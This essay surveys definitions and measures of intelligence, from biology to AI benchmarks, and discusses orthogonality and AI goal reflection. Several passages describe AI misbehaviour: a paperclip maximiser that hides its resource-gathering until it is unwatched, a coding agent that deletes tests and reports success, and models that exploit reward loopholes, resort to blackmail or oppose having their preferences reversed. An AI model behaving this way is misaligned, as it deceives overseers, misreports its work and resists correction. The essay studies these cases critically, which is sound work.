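C is the number of bits needed to describe the system. N is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs, where two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other.

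A table of all products of two one-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is 6.6/700, or about 0.01. Extending it to 10,000 entries of the same size lowers the density to about 0.0002. The method taught in schools works for numbers of any length and needs only the small table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all. Choi puts its density for n-digit numbers at 6.6n/800, which is 0.017 for two digits and 0.83 for a hundred. (He counts pairs of inputs, which overstates the number of different answers, since 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both give 12.) In his terms, a system memorises if its description has to grow with its outputs, and knows a subject if its outputs grow without limit while its description stays the same length.

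Measuring density addresses a problem with behavioural tests. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Choi calculates that a table covering every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, so the machine's density would be practically zero, however convincing it sounded.

The definition also doesn't require the answers to be right. Choi describes a system that generalises but gets things wrong as powerful but poorly calibrated. A model that deliberately failed an exam would therefore keep its intelligence score if its wrong answers were varied, but not if it answered "I don't know" every time.

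Choi argues that his measure captures the capacity behind goal achievement without specifying any goals. But he concedes that a source of truly random numbers also passes his test, so he excludes it by requiring correctness. Correctness depends on the subject and sometimes on a judge, so the measure still depends partly on the tester's goal. The measure is also poor at ranking. A human brain, with about 10¹⁴ bits in its synapses, has a very low density in any one subject, which Choi regards as the trade-off for covering so many. He relies instead on whether density keeps growing, but it does for both the brain and the multiplication method.

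### Search in living things

Biologists have a similar problem, because they can't ask a cell what it wants. Psychology offers limited help. In *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World*, Rees argues that the usual picture of intelligence as rational and goal-directed comes from nineteenth-century Europe, and that tests of animals still favour human strengths, such as vision.

The biologist Michael Levin looks for goals by interfering with a system and watching where it ends up. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, he and Chris Fields give the example of a salamander that loses a leg. Wherever the cut is, the cells grow rapidly and stop when the leg is complete. Reaching the same end from different starting points is evidence that the end is a goal, even if the cells have no thoughts. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*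 estimates intelligence by how well a system reaches good states without getting stuck at ones that are only better than those nearby. For example, a dog that can see food through a fence has to move away from the food for a while to get round the fence.

Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the scale of the largest goal that a system can reliably achieve despite obstacles and damage to its own parts. The salamander's cells together have a larger cognitive light cone than any single cell, because a leg is much bigger than a cell. This measure can compare systems with quite different goals, but it measures how large a goal is, not how skilfully the system pursues it.

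Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, measure the skill. They describe a problem by its possible states, the moves between them, the constraints on those moves, a way of evaluating states, and how far ahead the system can look. Search efficiency is then

K = log₁₀(cost of a random search / cost of the system's own search)

so each extra point means that the system searches ten times as efficiently.

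One of their cases is an amoeba crawling towards food about ten cell lengths away. A random walk at the speed these cells wander would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, while the amoeba takes about 100. The amoeba is 150 to 200 times as efficient as chance, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common formula halves the random-walk time and lowers K slightly, to about 1.9 or 2.0.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's other case is a flatworm in water containing barium, which destroys its head. Over 37 days the worm grows a new head that tolerates barium, and about 2,700 of its gene transcripts change in activity. They suppose that success requires changing a particular ten of these. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years, so K is about 21.

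Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate of 21 for the worm conservative, because it ignores many other things a random search would have to get right. But it also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, the random search would take about a millionth as long and K would fall to 15. The worm's figure depends mostly on how they defined the search, whereas the amoeba's is based on measured speeds. The gap between 2 and 21 also doesn't show that worms are far more intelligent than amoebas, because they define K only relative to a particular problem.

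It isn't clear whose intelligence K measures either. *Decision-making without a brain* reports that slime moulds chose efficiently between two uncertain sources of food, a task that researchers had previously given only to animals with brains. Each slime mould took the test once and couldn't learn from earlier trials, so the researchers attribute the strategy to evolution, and Chollet would call such an ability built in.

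Karl Friston's theory of active inference is a general account of what living things are trying to do. It says that an organism has a model of what it is likely to sense, and acts to keep its sensations close to the model's predictions. A person whose model predicts a body temperature of 37 °C can respond to feeling cold by revising the prediction or by putting on a coat. The organism keeps a quantity called free energy low. Free energy is never less than the surprise of what the organism senses, which is −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the model gave to the observation o. When planning, the organism favours actions with low risk, meaning that the expected results are close to the preferred ones, and low ambiguity, meaning that the results will be informative about the state of the world. Chis-Ciure and Levin suggest using free energy to evaluate states in their own measure.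 They would still need to know what a system wants, because its wants are now among the model's predictions, and someone has to discover those predictions, such as the 37 °C in this example.

### Intelligence on the animal model

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, argue that biology offers AI developers a wider range of strategies than making neural networks larger. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, draws conclusions about safety from a similar starting point. He defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment creatively and opportunistically in almost any situation it meets, including very novel ones. The agent does this on its own behalf, and its utility function may be too complex even for the agent to know.

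Minai lists the qualities such an agent needs, including autonomy, its own motivation, creativity and lifelong learning, and contrasts them with those of a safe servant, such as obedience, honesty and transparency. He argues that even a robot waiter would need the first set of qualities, because without them it would keep asking for instructions or making bad choices. But an agent with imagination and its own aims can also deceive and disobey, and as it learns, it may lose any good behaviour its makers gave it.

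He therefore thinks people should aim for bounded alignment, by analogy with bounded rationality. An agent's behaviour should almost always be acceptable to almost everyone it affects, and people should expect no more of it than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. Even this would require, in his view, building machines whose minds people can understand and teaching them values in stages from the beginning of training, as children learn them. He thinks today's practice of training a model on huge amounts of data and correcting it afterwards improves only its surface behaviour and leaves its underlying tendencies untamed.

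His advice about early training could be right under any definition of intelligence, but his claim that perfect safety is impossible depends more on the definition. If general intelligence includes acting on one's own behalf, a fully obedient machine can't have it, but such a machine might still be useful. Language models can already work through dozens of steps of a software repair, though nobody designed them to feel curiosity or a drive for self-preservation.

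"Almost always acceptable" may also be too weak a standard. Minai expects millions or billions of these agents. If a billion of them each took 1,000 actions a day and one action in a million was unacceptable, they would take a million unacceptable actions every day. Societies tolerate bad behaviour from people and dogs partly because one person or dog can do limited damage. Minai accepts that much more intelligent machines might be as far beyond human control as humans are beyond the control of chimpanzees.

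### A rock, a library, a bacterium, a market and a language model

A good measure should rank a rock lowest and give sensible results for less familiar cases. Choi scores the rock and the language model himself, and his result for lookup tables also applies to the library. The other entries come from applying each definition as written.

| | Rock | Library | Bacterium | Market | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
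| Convergent goals | None | None by its own efforts | Some, since it finds food and multiplies | Many, but for its traders | Few in a chat, more with tools and money |
| Optimisation power | Depends on the order chosen | Depends on the order chosen | High if the order is by food | Depends on whose preferences count | High on tasks it tries to do |
| Empowerment | Zero | Zero | Low | Unclear, as it has no single set of actions | Depends on its tools |
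| Intelligence density | About zero | Falls as it adds books | Depends on which outputs count | Depends on which outputs count | Keeps growing |
| Search efficiency | No goal to search for | No goal to search for | Above chance at finding food | Depends on the goal chosen | Depends on the task |
| Minai's definition | No | No | Weakly | Unclear | A first step at best |

Optimisation power can make the rock look intelligent. If the rock rolls to the lowest of 1,024 places and we rank places by height, it scores 10 bits. Search efficiency has the same problem if a tester treats the bottom of the hill as the rock's goal. Levin's method of interfering with a system helps here, because a rock stops when it meets a wall, whereas a bacterium can turn and swim another way.

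A library contains more knowledge than any bacterium, but on its own it seems to do nothing with it. A reader and the library together can answer questions that neither could answer alone, and Choi's rule would count both because it includes everything that contributes to the output. ARC-AGI-3 raised the same problem of what to count, because it was unclear whether a model's memory was part of the system taking the test.

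A market can allocate goods well even though nobody in it intends the overall result. Levin has begun to treat economies as collective intelligences. The title of his 2026 article with Lyons, listed in The Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers*, describes "shared models of relative scarcities" as what binds such a collective together. Prices fit that description well. But we can score a market only after deciding what it is for, and its buyers and sellers would disagree about that.

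The language model's empowerment depends heavily on its surroundings. If it can reply only "yes" or "no", each reply carries at most 1 bit into the world. If it can choose among 1,000 computer commands with different effects, each choice can carry almost 10 bits, even though the model is no more intelligent.

### What counts as a different outcome?

Any measure that counts outcomes depends on how the tester groups them. A driver who finds the right house among 1,024 scores 10 bits of optimisation power. If we count eight parking spots at every house as separate outcomes, the score is still 10, because 8 out of 8,192 is the same share as 1 out of 1,024. But if we count eight spots at the right house and only one at each of the others, 8 out of 1,031 outcomes are right, and the score falls to about 7.

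Choi replies that physicists also describe matter as quarks, nuclei or atoms depending on the question, and that this isn't considered a flaw in physics. He adds that a different level of description may double or halve a system's density but won't stop the density from growing. Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that researchers who use their measure must at least state their choices. Their example is a small brain circuit, where a random search could run through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of signals, and each would give a different K.

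These replies are good enough for comparing two systems on one problem with one list of outcomes, but they don't support a single scale from bacteria to language models. For safety work, the tester could group outcomes by how much they matter to people. That introduces the tester's own values, which the tester can state without knowing what the machine wants.

Optimisation power, search efficiency and active inference also need some account of which outcomes the system prefers. This account can be a simple ranking inferred from the system's behaviour, which is less demanding than specifying a fixed reward. The tester should infer the ranking from some situations and check it in others. Otherwise even a rock could get a perfect score, because whatever it does could be taken as what it prefers. This method works well for flatworms, but it may fail for systems that have a reason to mislead the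 tester.

### Power mistaken for intelligence

Empowerment and the achievement of convergent goals have a different weakness as measures, because they count influence as intelligence. A dull heir to a fortune can bring about more outcomes than a brilliant prisoner. One remedy is to measure how much a system gains relative to where it started. An investor who turns $1,000 into $2,000 has gained 100%, while one who turns $1 million into $1.05 million has gained only 5% but is still far more powerful. Comparing systems that start with equal resources and tools would remove much of the problem, though some would still do better because their skills happened to suit those tools.

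Another reply is that safety researchers care about power anyway, since a powerful but unintelligent system can do great harm. That is a reason to measure power, but separately from intelligence, because the remedies differ. Taking away a system's tools immediately reduces its power without changing its intelligence.

Developers should be particularly careful about training a system to score well on such measures. A machine that could take over a company's servers but doesn't would score lower as a result. One participant in the discussion of convergent goals suggested reversing the idea, so that a machine would try to keep as many goals as possible within reach of humans and other agents.

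None of these measures fully solves the problem of the paperclip maximiser, because they all depend on what a system does while someone is watching. A maximiser that expects people to switch it off for gathering resources may gather none until it can do so safely. It would then score low on the measure meant to detect it, unless testers could put it in situations where it saw no reason to wait.

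## Does intelligence include judging which goals are worth having?

A paperclip maximiser could be extremely good at making paperclips without evaluating whether anyone needs more of them. Bostrom would still call it highly intelligent, because he defines intelligence as skill at fitting means to ends. Some philosophers think his definition leaves out judgement about the ends themselves. If they are right, a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity might also be able to recognise that it shouldn't.

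### One word, two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, apply this thought to what they regard as the standard argument that AI could end the human species:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

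They accept both premises, but think each is true only under a different meaning of "intelligence". In the premise about control, the word means general intelligence, the kind humans have but to a greater degree. Bostrom describes a superintelligence as far better than people at thinking in almost every area that matters. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so such a machine should be able to do the same. In the orthogonality thesis, the word means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal without questioning it.

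If the meaning of "intelligence" changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. The same mistake would let us argue that feathers are light, nothing light is dark, and therefore crows don't have dark feathers. Müller and Cannon set out the possible combinations in a table.

| | Orthogonality thesis | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
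| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

One way to rescue the argument is to take "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout. A defender would then have to claim that a superintelligent machine couldn't or wouldn't reflect on its goals, that reflection would never change them, or that the machine would change them without acting differently. Müller and Cannon answer that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

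The other way is to use instrumental intelligence throughout. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they are no threat to humanity because they can't reason about anything beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it can reason about its power supply. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. To take over the world, a machine would need the general's ability.

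Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to the standard argument, it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But the same argument assumes it could never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon think this distinction between possible and impossible thoughts is arbitrary.

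Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. First, a defender could claim that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. But then human extinction would be bad only by the defender's own standards, and Müller and Cannon would expect anyone relying on this view to state and justify it. Second, a defender could say that the machine might see that its goal was wrong without being moved to change it. That would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary, and it raises an old dispute in ethics about whether someone can truly know that an act is right and feel no motivation to do it.

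### Häggström's defence

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any thinking that people can. He also rules out a machine that changes its goal without acting on the change, because he takes an AI's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal.

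His main argument is that reflection would rarely lead to a new goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals it needs a standard, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. If keeping its goal would lead to a billion paperclips and switching would lead to a thousand, it keeps its goal. It would switch only in unusual cases, such as when a more powerful AI promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser switches and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses.

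Häggström also finds the list of impossible thoughts ambiguous, because being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider everything on the list, but greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the machine's only standard of importance is winning at Go, then nothing else matters more by that standard, and failing to conclude otherwise would not be a gap in its intelligence.

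Häggström allows for one large exception, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It is possible that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels the agent to act on them. If so, the maximiser would give up its goal. He is sceptical, but thinks we should assign the Tall Order some probability. Suppose that probability is 20%, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. The overall risk is then 8%, which is lower but not negligible. Zero may also be too optimistic, since the true morality might not favour human survival. If only pleasure mattered, for instance, a machine might replace people with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

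### Which steps survive?

In an online discussion with the two philosophers, one critic pointed out that most people who worry about superintelligence think only that it could escape human control, not that it certainly would. The philosophers agreed that this was important and might change the structure of their argument. Others objected that the orthogonality thesis is about an agent's goals, not its beliefs, so a machine could know that making paperclips was wrong and still make them. The philosophers answered that they interpreted the thesis to mean that the machine can't even consider such a thought. This is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, which is only about which goals can be combined with which levels of intelligence.

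Another critic offered AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, as an example of a superintelligence with a stable goal. This is less convincing because, as Müller and Cannon had noted, AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their rewards, so they can't show what happens when a system does reflect on its goals. Müller and Cannon also admitted that they had no theory of goals and couldn't say whether judging anything requires some goal that stays fixed. They stressed that they were criticising one argument, not claiming that AI was safe.

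Müller and Cannon are right that a machine able to take over the world would almost certainly be able to think about its own goals, so the case for danger should not assume otherwise. But reflection can lead to different goals. Two equally clever people can think hard about politics all their lives and stay loyal to rival countries. The case for existential risk requires only that a system capable of escaping control could keep a harmful goal, and they do not show that this is unlikely. Their line between permitted thoughts and others is not wholly arbitrary, because every thought on the permitted side helps to win at Go. But some thoughts on the other side would help too, since a machine known for breaking promises would find it harder to make deals.

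The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow goal and see that ecosystems were worth more. Häggström replied that if it did, maximising paperclips had never really been its goal. He concedes that this reply is a little circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals. His defence works for a machine built around one explicit goal that it uses to judge everything else. People don't seem to be built that way, and language models may not be either, so we can infer much less from it about how their goals would change.

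### Putting good judgement into the definition

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, would not call the paperclip maximiser intelligent. For them, an intelligent machine responds to normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count for or against adopting an end. They welcome Russell's proposal that a machine should be uncertain about human objectives and try to learn them, but they think he should have gone further, because people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. Their machine would judge for itself which ends are good, though they don't claim that it would have free will or virtue in Kant's sense.

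A machine that serves good reasons could be harder to control than Russell's, which treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence of what people want. For a machine that serves good reasons, that decision is useful evidence only if the person is likely to be right. Wright and Sparks expect their approach to explain what kind of uncertainty about ends a machine needs. But a machine that was very confident in mistaken moral reasoning would have little reason to let people switch it off.

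Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar definition through biology. Like Simon, he starts from the fact that no agent can examine every possible future, so agents need a way to ignore almost everything. Living things use values for this. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it has to find out whether it is poisonous. Heylighen argues that because knowledge and values evolved together, real intelligence can't be separated from values in the way the orthogonality thesis requires.

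He thinks the same is true of language models, which learn from human writing what is acceptable as well as what is true. A model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would not suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

The argument about possible futures is a good one against a machine that compares every option, but the values that help an agent focus don't have to be moral. A burglar, for example, knows which windows, alarms and neighbours matter to a burglary. Heylighen's claim about language models also mostly concerns what they learn from text. Developers train systems on rewards too, and he describes how such systems exploit loopholes in the reward. He also accepts that models need safeguards, because a criminal might ask one for help, or a model might resort to blackmail while trying to help a well-meaning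 user. So language models may well tend to pick up human values, but his argument doesn't show that they have to act on them.

### Keeping wisdom separate

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) prefers to keep the narrow meaning of intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal, and to use "wisdom" for judging whether anyone should pursue it. He describes a coding agent told to clean up a project's files. It deletes the tests and some inconvenient files, then reports success. The agent could carry out its plan, but it didn't understand what it should have left alone.

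Chang would add a separate layer of control above the part of the system that pursues goals. Before the system acts, this layer would have to decide how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to include, and which losses would be irreversible. It would refer hard cases to people, who could also revise its values. Some values would be protected from revision, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would change what he wanted.

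One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would do all this anyway, since long-term effects and irreversible losses matter to almost any goal. Chang replies that an optimiser accepts whatever goal it has, and that the orthogonality thesis shows intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it. Neither reply would persuade Wright and Sparks, who reject the narrow definition that both replies assume. Chang's empirical argument is better. Language models are far more capable than those of three years ago, and although this may have reduced their tendency to flatter users and make things up, it hasn't removed it. Chang also admits that the boundary isn't sharp, because a model trained on human deliberation may pick up ways of reasoning that look wise.

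### Behaving appropriately

Other researchers have tried to describe good behaviour without starting from a goal to maximise. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that people mostly do what is appropriate to their role and situation. In their model, the brain continues a pattern from what came before, much as a language model continues a text. This is usually automatic. For example, people lower their voices indoors without working out the consequences of shouting. They deliberate only when a situation is unfamiliar and a lot depends on it.

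Communities maintain their standards of appropriateness by approving of some behaviour and disapproving of the rest. The standards differ between roles, so swearing may suit an AI that helps write comedy but not one that teaches young children. They can also be arbitrary and sometimes change quickly. In one experiment that Leibo and colleagues describe, a minority of about 25% was enough to get the whole group to adopt its convention. They think a society can work well without shared goals, but that it needs ways of settling conflicts between people whose goals will always differ.

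Their account changes how some familiar safety problems look. In 2016, researchers worried that it would be hard to write a reward that made a cleaning robot throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a lost phone, and that covered every similar case. Leibo and colleagues point out that people can now tell a robot based on a language model to behave as a human cleaner would. They would say that a model has lost track of its role when a user tricks it into misbehaving. But they were writing in 2024, and they played down reinforcement learning's part in building powerful systems. Developers can now train models on whatever reasoning led to a correct answer, as the ARC Prize Foundation described for grid puzzles, so exactly what they reward again matters a great deal.

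Appropriate behaviour can also be terrible. Leibo and colleagues give the example of slavery, which many societies once considered appropriate. A machine that had learned the standards of such a society perfectly would have helped to maintain slavery.

### Reasons behind preferences

If machines should serve people, an obvious plan is to find out what people prefer and give them more of it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges this plan, beginning with how researchers infer preferences from behaviour. They often assume that a person chooses option c with a probability proportional to

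exp(β × EU(c))

where EU(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person chooses the best option more and more often. Suppose tea has a utility of 1 for someone and coffee 0. With β = 3, the formula predicts that they will choose tea about 95% of the time. But if coffee has a utility of 1, tea 0 and β is −3, the prediction is exactly the same. The person's choices therefore fit someone who likes tea and chooses well, but also someone who likes coffee and nearly always chooses badly. The second explanation is absurd, but a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which the paper cites, shows that a general preference for simpler explanations isn't enough to rule it out.

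Even if an AI system identifies people's preferences correctly, satisfying them might be the wrong goal. People form preferences from reasons and values, and expected utility theory does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while using AI systems, so a system can gain their approval by changing what they want. For example, a news app could show its readers more and more infuriating stories until they enjoyed no other kind, and it would then satisfy their current preferences perfectly.

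*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes instead that each system meet standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. A good tutor, for instance, sometimes refuses to give a pupil the answer, even if the pupil wants it. Such standards give developers a more definite target than human values in general. But people have to be able to agree on them, and a standard written for a tutor may be little help if the system starts doing something no tutor has done.

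### Knowing the limits of one's methods

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) discuss problems where no calculation gives the right answer. For example, the values at stake may not fit on one scale, the decision may change what the person wants, or nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes. People handle such problems using rules of thumb and stories about what might happen. Johnson and colleagues think wisdom also requires managing these methods well, by looking for missing information, choosing between conflicting rules, and checking whether the result makes sense. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

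Johnson and colleagues would train machines in strategies like these instead of giving them the "right" values, since people disagree about values and today's values may turn out to be mistaken. One such strategy is to avoid an action if it might be harmful by any of several human norms. They also argue that AI systems are bad at judging what they know, but much of the evidence is from 2024 and may not apply to current models.

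Knowing the limits of one's methods helps in pursuing bad goals as well as good ones. A paperclip maximiser that checked its plans and took expert advice would make fewer mistakes in turning the Earth into paperclips. Johnson and colleagues are hopeful because people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good. But people also feel guilt and shame, which help to keep them cooperative, and a machine might have the reasoning without the feelings. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether someone could use a wise AI for malicious ends.

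### What a new definition can't do

If "intelligent" includes good judgement about goals, the paperclip maximiser is not intelligent, but it still has its factories and plans and is just as dangerous to the people in its way. Müller and Cannon similarly conclude that very capable instrumental AI could do great and perhaps catastrophic damage, although they would not call it superintelligent.

The narrow definition can mislead people too, if they forget that the orthogonality thesis is not a claim about how likely a machine trained in a particular way is to have a harmful goal.

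By Carnap's tests, the broader definition is closer to how some people use the word but less exact, because people disagree about which goals are worth having. It is also less useful for predicting harm if it leads researchers to combine ability and judgement in one score. Suppose a tester marks each out of 10 and takes the average. A system with 9 for ability and 1 for judgement gets the same average as one with 5 for each, but it could be far more dangerous. Chang's separation of intelligence from wisdom avoids this problem, even if some of his arguments for it are weak.

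### Does general ability lead to reflection on goals?

Whether or not judging goals counts as intelligence, the training that makes a system generally capable might also make it likely to examine its goals and give up bad ones. Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the AI revises it. If most goals stay where they start, a machine would keep almost any goal developers gave it, and a careless choice could be disastrous. If every path leads to the same goal, the starting point hardly matters. If the paths lead to a handful of different goals, developers would need to choose a starting point close enough to a good one.

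Heylighen cites studies in which language models that were better at reasoning also seemed better at moral reasoning. That is encouraging, but a model that has read many moral arguments should be able to produce more of them, whether or not it applies them to its own choices. Mazeika and colleagues' work on GPT-4o suggested that a model's choices may not match what it says when asked directly about its values.

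In the same experiments, the larger models opposed having their preferences reversed. This is closer to Häggström's view that an agent will protect its goals than to the hope that more capable agents will keep theirs open to revision. But stated preferences are weak evidence of what a model would do.

Evidence from people is hard to apply to machines. People do question their goals, but they began with social instincts and grew up among others who praised and blamed them. Even so, they haven't all reached the same conclusions.

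A more direct test would give models of increasing ability a long task whose goal turns out, halfway through, to be pointless or harmful, with instructions that do not mention ethics. Researchers could record whether more capable models questioned the goal more often, and whether they then acted differently. An objection would not necessarily show reflection, because the model might object only because its developers had trained it to refuse such requests. A model that questioned a goal its training had rewarded it for pursuing would be stronger evidence.

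## Can AI systems be put in a single order of capability?

Chang's proposal to separate ability from judgement does not settle how to rate ability. A model may be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at software, so anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how to combine results from different fields.

### Dominance and weighting

Suppose three systems take tests in three families of tasks, each with a maximum score of 100.

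| | Mathematics | Software | Writing | Average at equal weights | Average if software counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Y | 60 | 60 | 45 | 55 | 56.25 |
| Z | 50 | 25 | 40 | 38.3 | 35 |

One system dominates another if it does at least as well in every family and better in at least one. X and Y both dominate Z, so no set of positive weights can rank Z above either of them. But X is better than Y at mathematics and writing, while Y is better at software, so neither dominates the other. Dominance therefore gives only a partial order, like Hutter's comparison of agents after every possible history.

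An average puts all the systems in a single order, but that order depends on the weights. X leads if all families count equally, Y leads if software counts twice as much as each of the others, and they tie if it counts one and a half times as much. An election like Alexander's would rank X higher, by two families to one.

Equal weights don't avoid the problem either. Suppose the tester switches to a harder mathematics test, on which X scores 65, Y 55 and Z 45. The order in mathematics is the same as before, but X's overall average is now 51.7 and Y's is 53.3, so Y overtakes X. An average depends on the gaps between scores, which a tester can change by choosing different questions, whereas dominance depends only on the order within each family.

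The leading models of September 2026 were in a similar position to X and Y. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. It ranks first overall but does not dominate Fable, which scored 167 on the software version to Astra's 164.

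Dominance becomes rarer as the number of families grows. If two systems were equally likely to win each family, and the results were unrelated, one would win every family a quarter of the time if there were three, but only about once in 500 times if there were ten. In practice the results are closely related, so a single ranking is less arbitrary than this calculation suggests.

### Does one factor explain most of the differences?

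People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this with factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlations. They call the main one g, for general intelligence, and IQ tests are designed to estimate it.

AI models show a similar pattern, but one factor may not be enough to explain it. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three factors explained the results better than one. They interpreted these factors as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The study predates models trained to reason at length before answering, so the factors may be different now.

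Even a very strong common factor wouldn't prove that models have one underlying ability. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 4 to 14, for example, because both increase with age. Similarly, if developers have improved many skills at once by using more data and computing power, those skills will be strongly correlated in a sample of models from 2019 to 2026. This general improvement separates models released in the same month much less, so one factor could explain most of the difference between GPT-4 and Astra but little of that between Astra and Fable.

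The common factor also depends on which tests people choose. Many new benchmarks test mathematics and coding, partly because a computer can check the answers. If an index includes more of these tests, its "general" factor will reflect skill at mathematics and coding more, and models good at them will appear to have improved in general capability.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch can't simply average all the scores, because few models have taken the same tests and the older tests are too easy for recent models. It uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. The formula is

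score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the capability of model m, and D is the difficulty of benchmark b. The discrimination α measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a benchmark has a discrimination of 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 2 units above that level scores 88%, and a model 1 unit below it scores 27%, so scores of 88% and 27% correspond to a capability gap of 3 units. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the known scores.

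This lets Epoch compare models that have no tests in common, much as one can compare two chess players who have never met by their results against opponents they have both played. But the links are often weak, because most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. The index covers roughly 200 models and 50 benchmarks, whereas an exam for people may have thousands of test-takers and hundreds of questions.

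The zero and the unit of Epoch's scale are arbitrary, as they were for the traveller's utilities. Epoch originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later changed the scale so that GPT-5 scored 150. It therefore makes no sense to say that a model scoring 165 is 10% more capable than GPT-5.

The spacing between scores also depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 50% to 73% counts for as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. Another curve might fit the data about as well and space the models differently. Epoch also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, which is hard to justify for tests that different people designed for different purposes. Changing the curve would usually have little effect on the order of models that are far apart, but it could change how large the gaps between them look.

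### One capacity or many?

Whether people think a single index makes sense depends partly on what they take intelligence to be. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two positions that researchers often take without stating them. Realists think that intelligence is a single capacity that science can discover, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Pluralists think that there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of agent and its environment, with no common standard for comparing them.

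One example pluralists give is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. This works very well in a desert, but an animal in a forest would do better to use landmarks. Realists reply that both animals are solving the same problem, finding a good route under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that "finding a route" is a description that people impose on the ant.

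Realists and pluralists can also draw opposite conclusions from the same results. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues saw GPT-4's success in many fields as a sign of an early, incomplete general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell had argued in 2021 that success at particular tasks need not be a step towards general intelligence. She cited the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared calling such success a step towards general intelligence to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

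Strict pluralism is hard to apply. If we can judge a system only within its own environment, every species that has survived counts as intelligent, and Oldenburg and colleagues accept that the word then no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties would be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. Language models are easier to compare than ants and people, because a tester can give two models the same files, tools and instructions and see which is better at repairing software.

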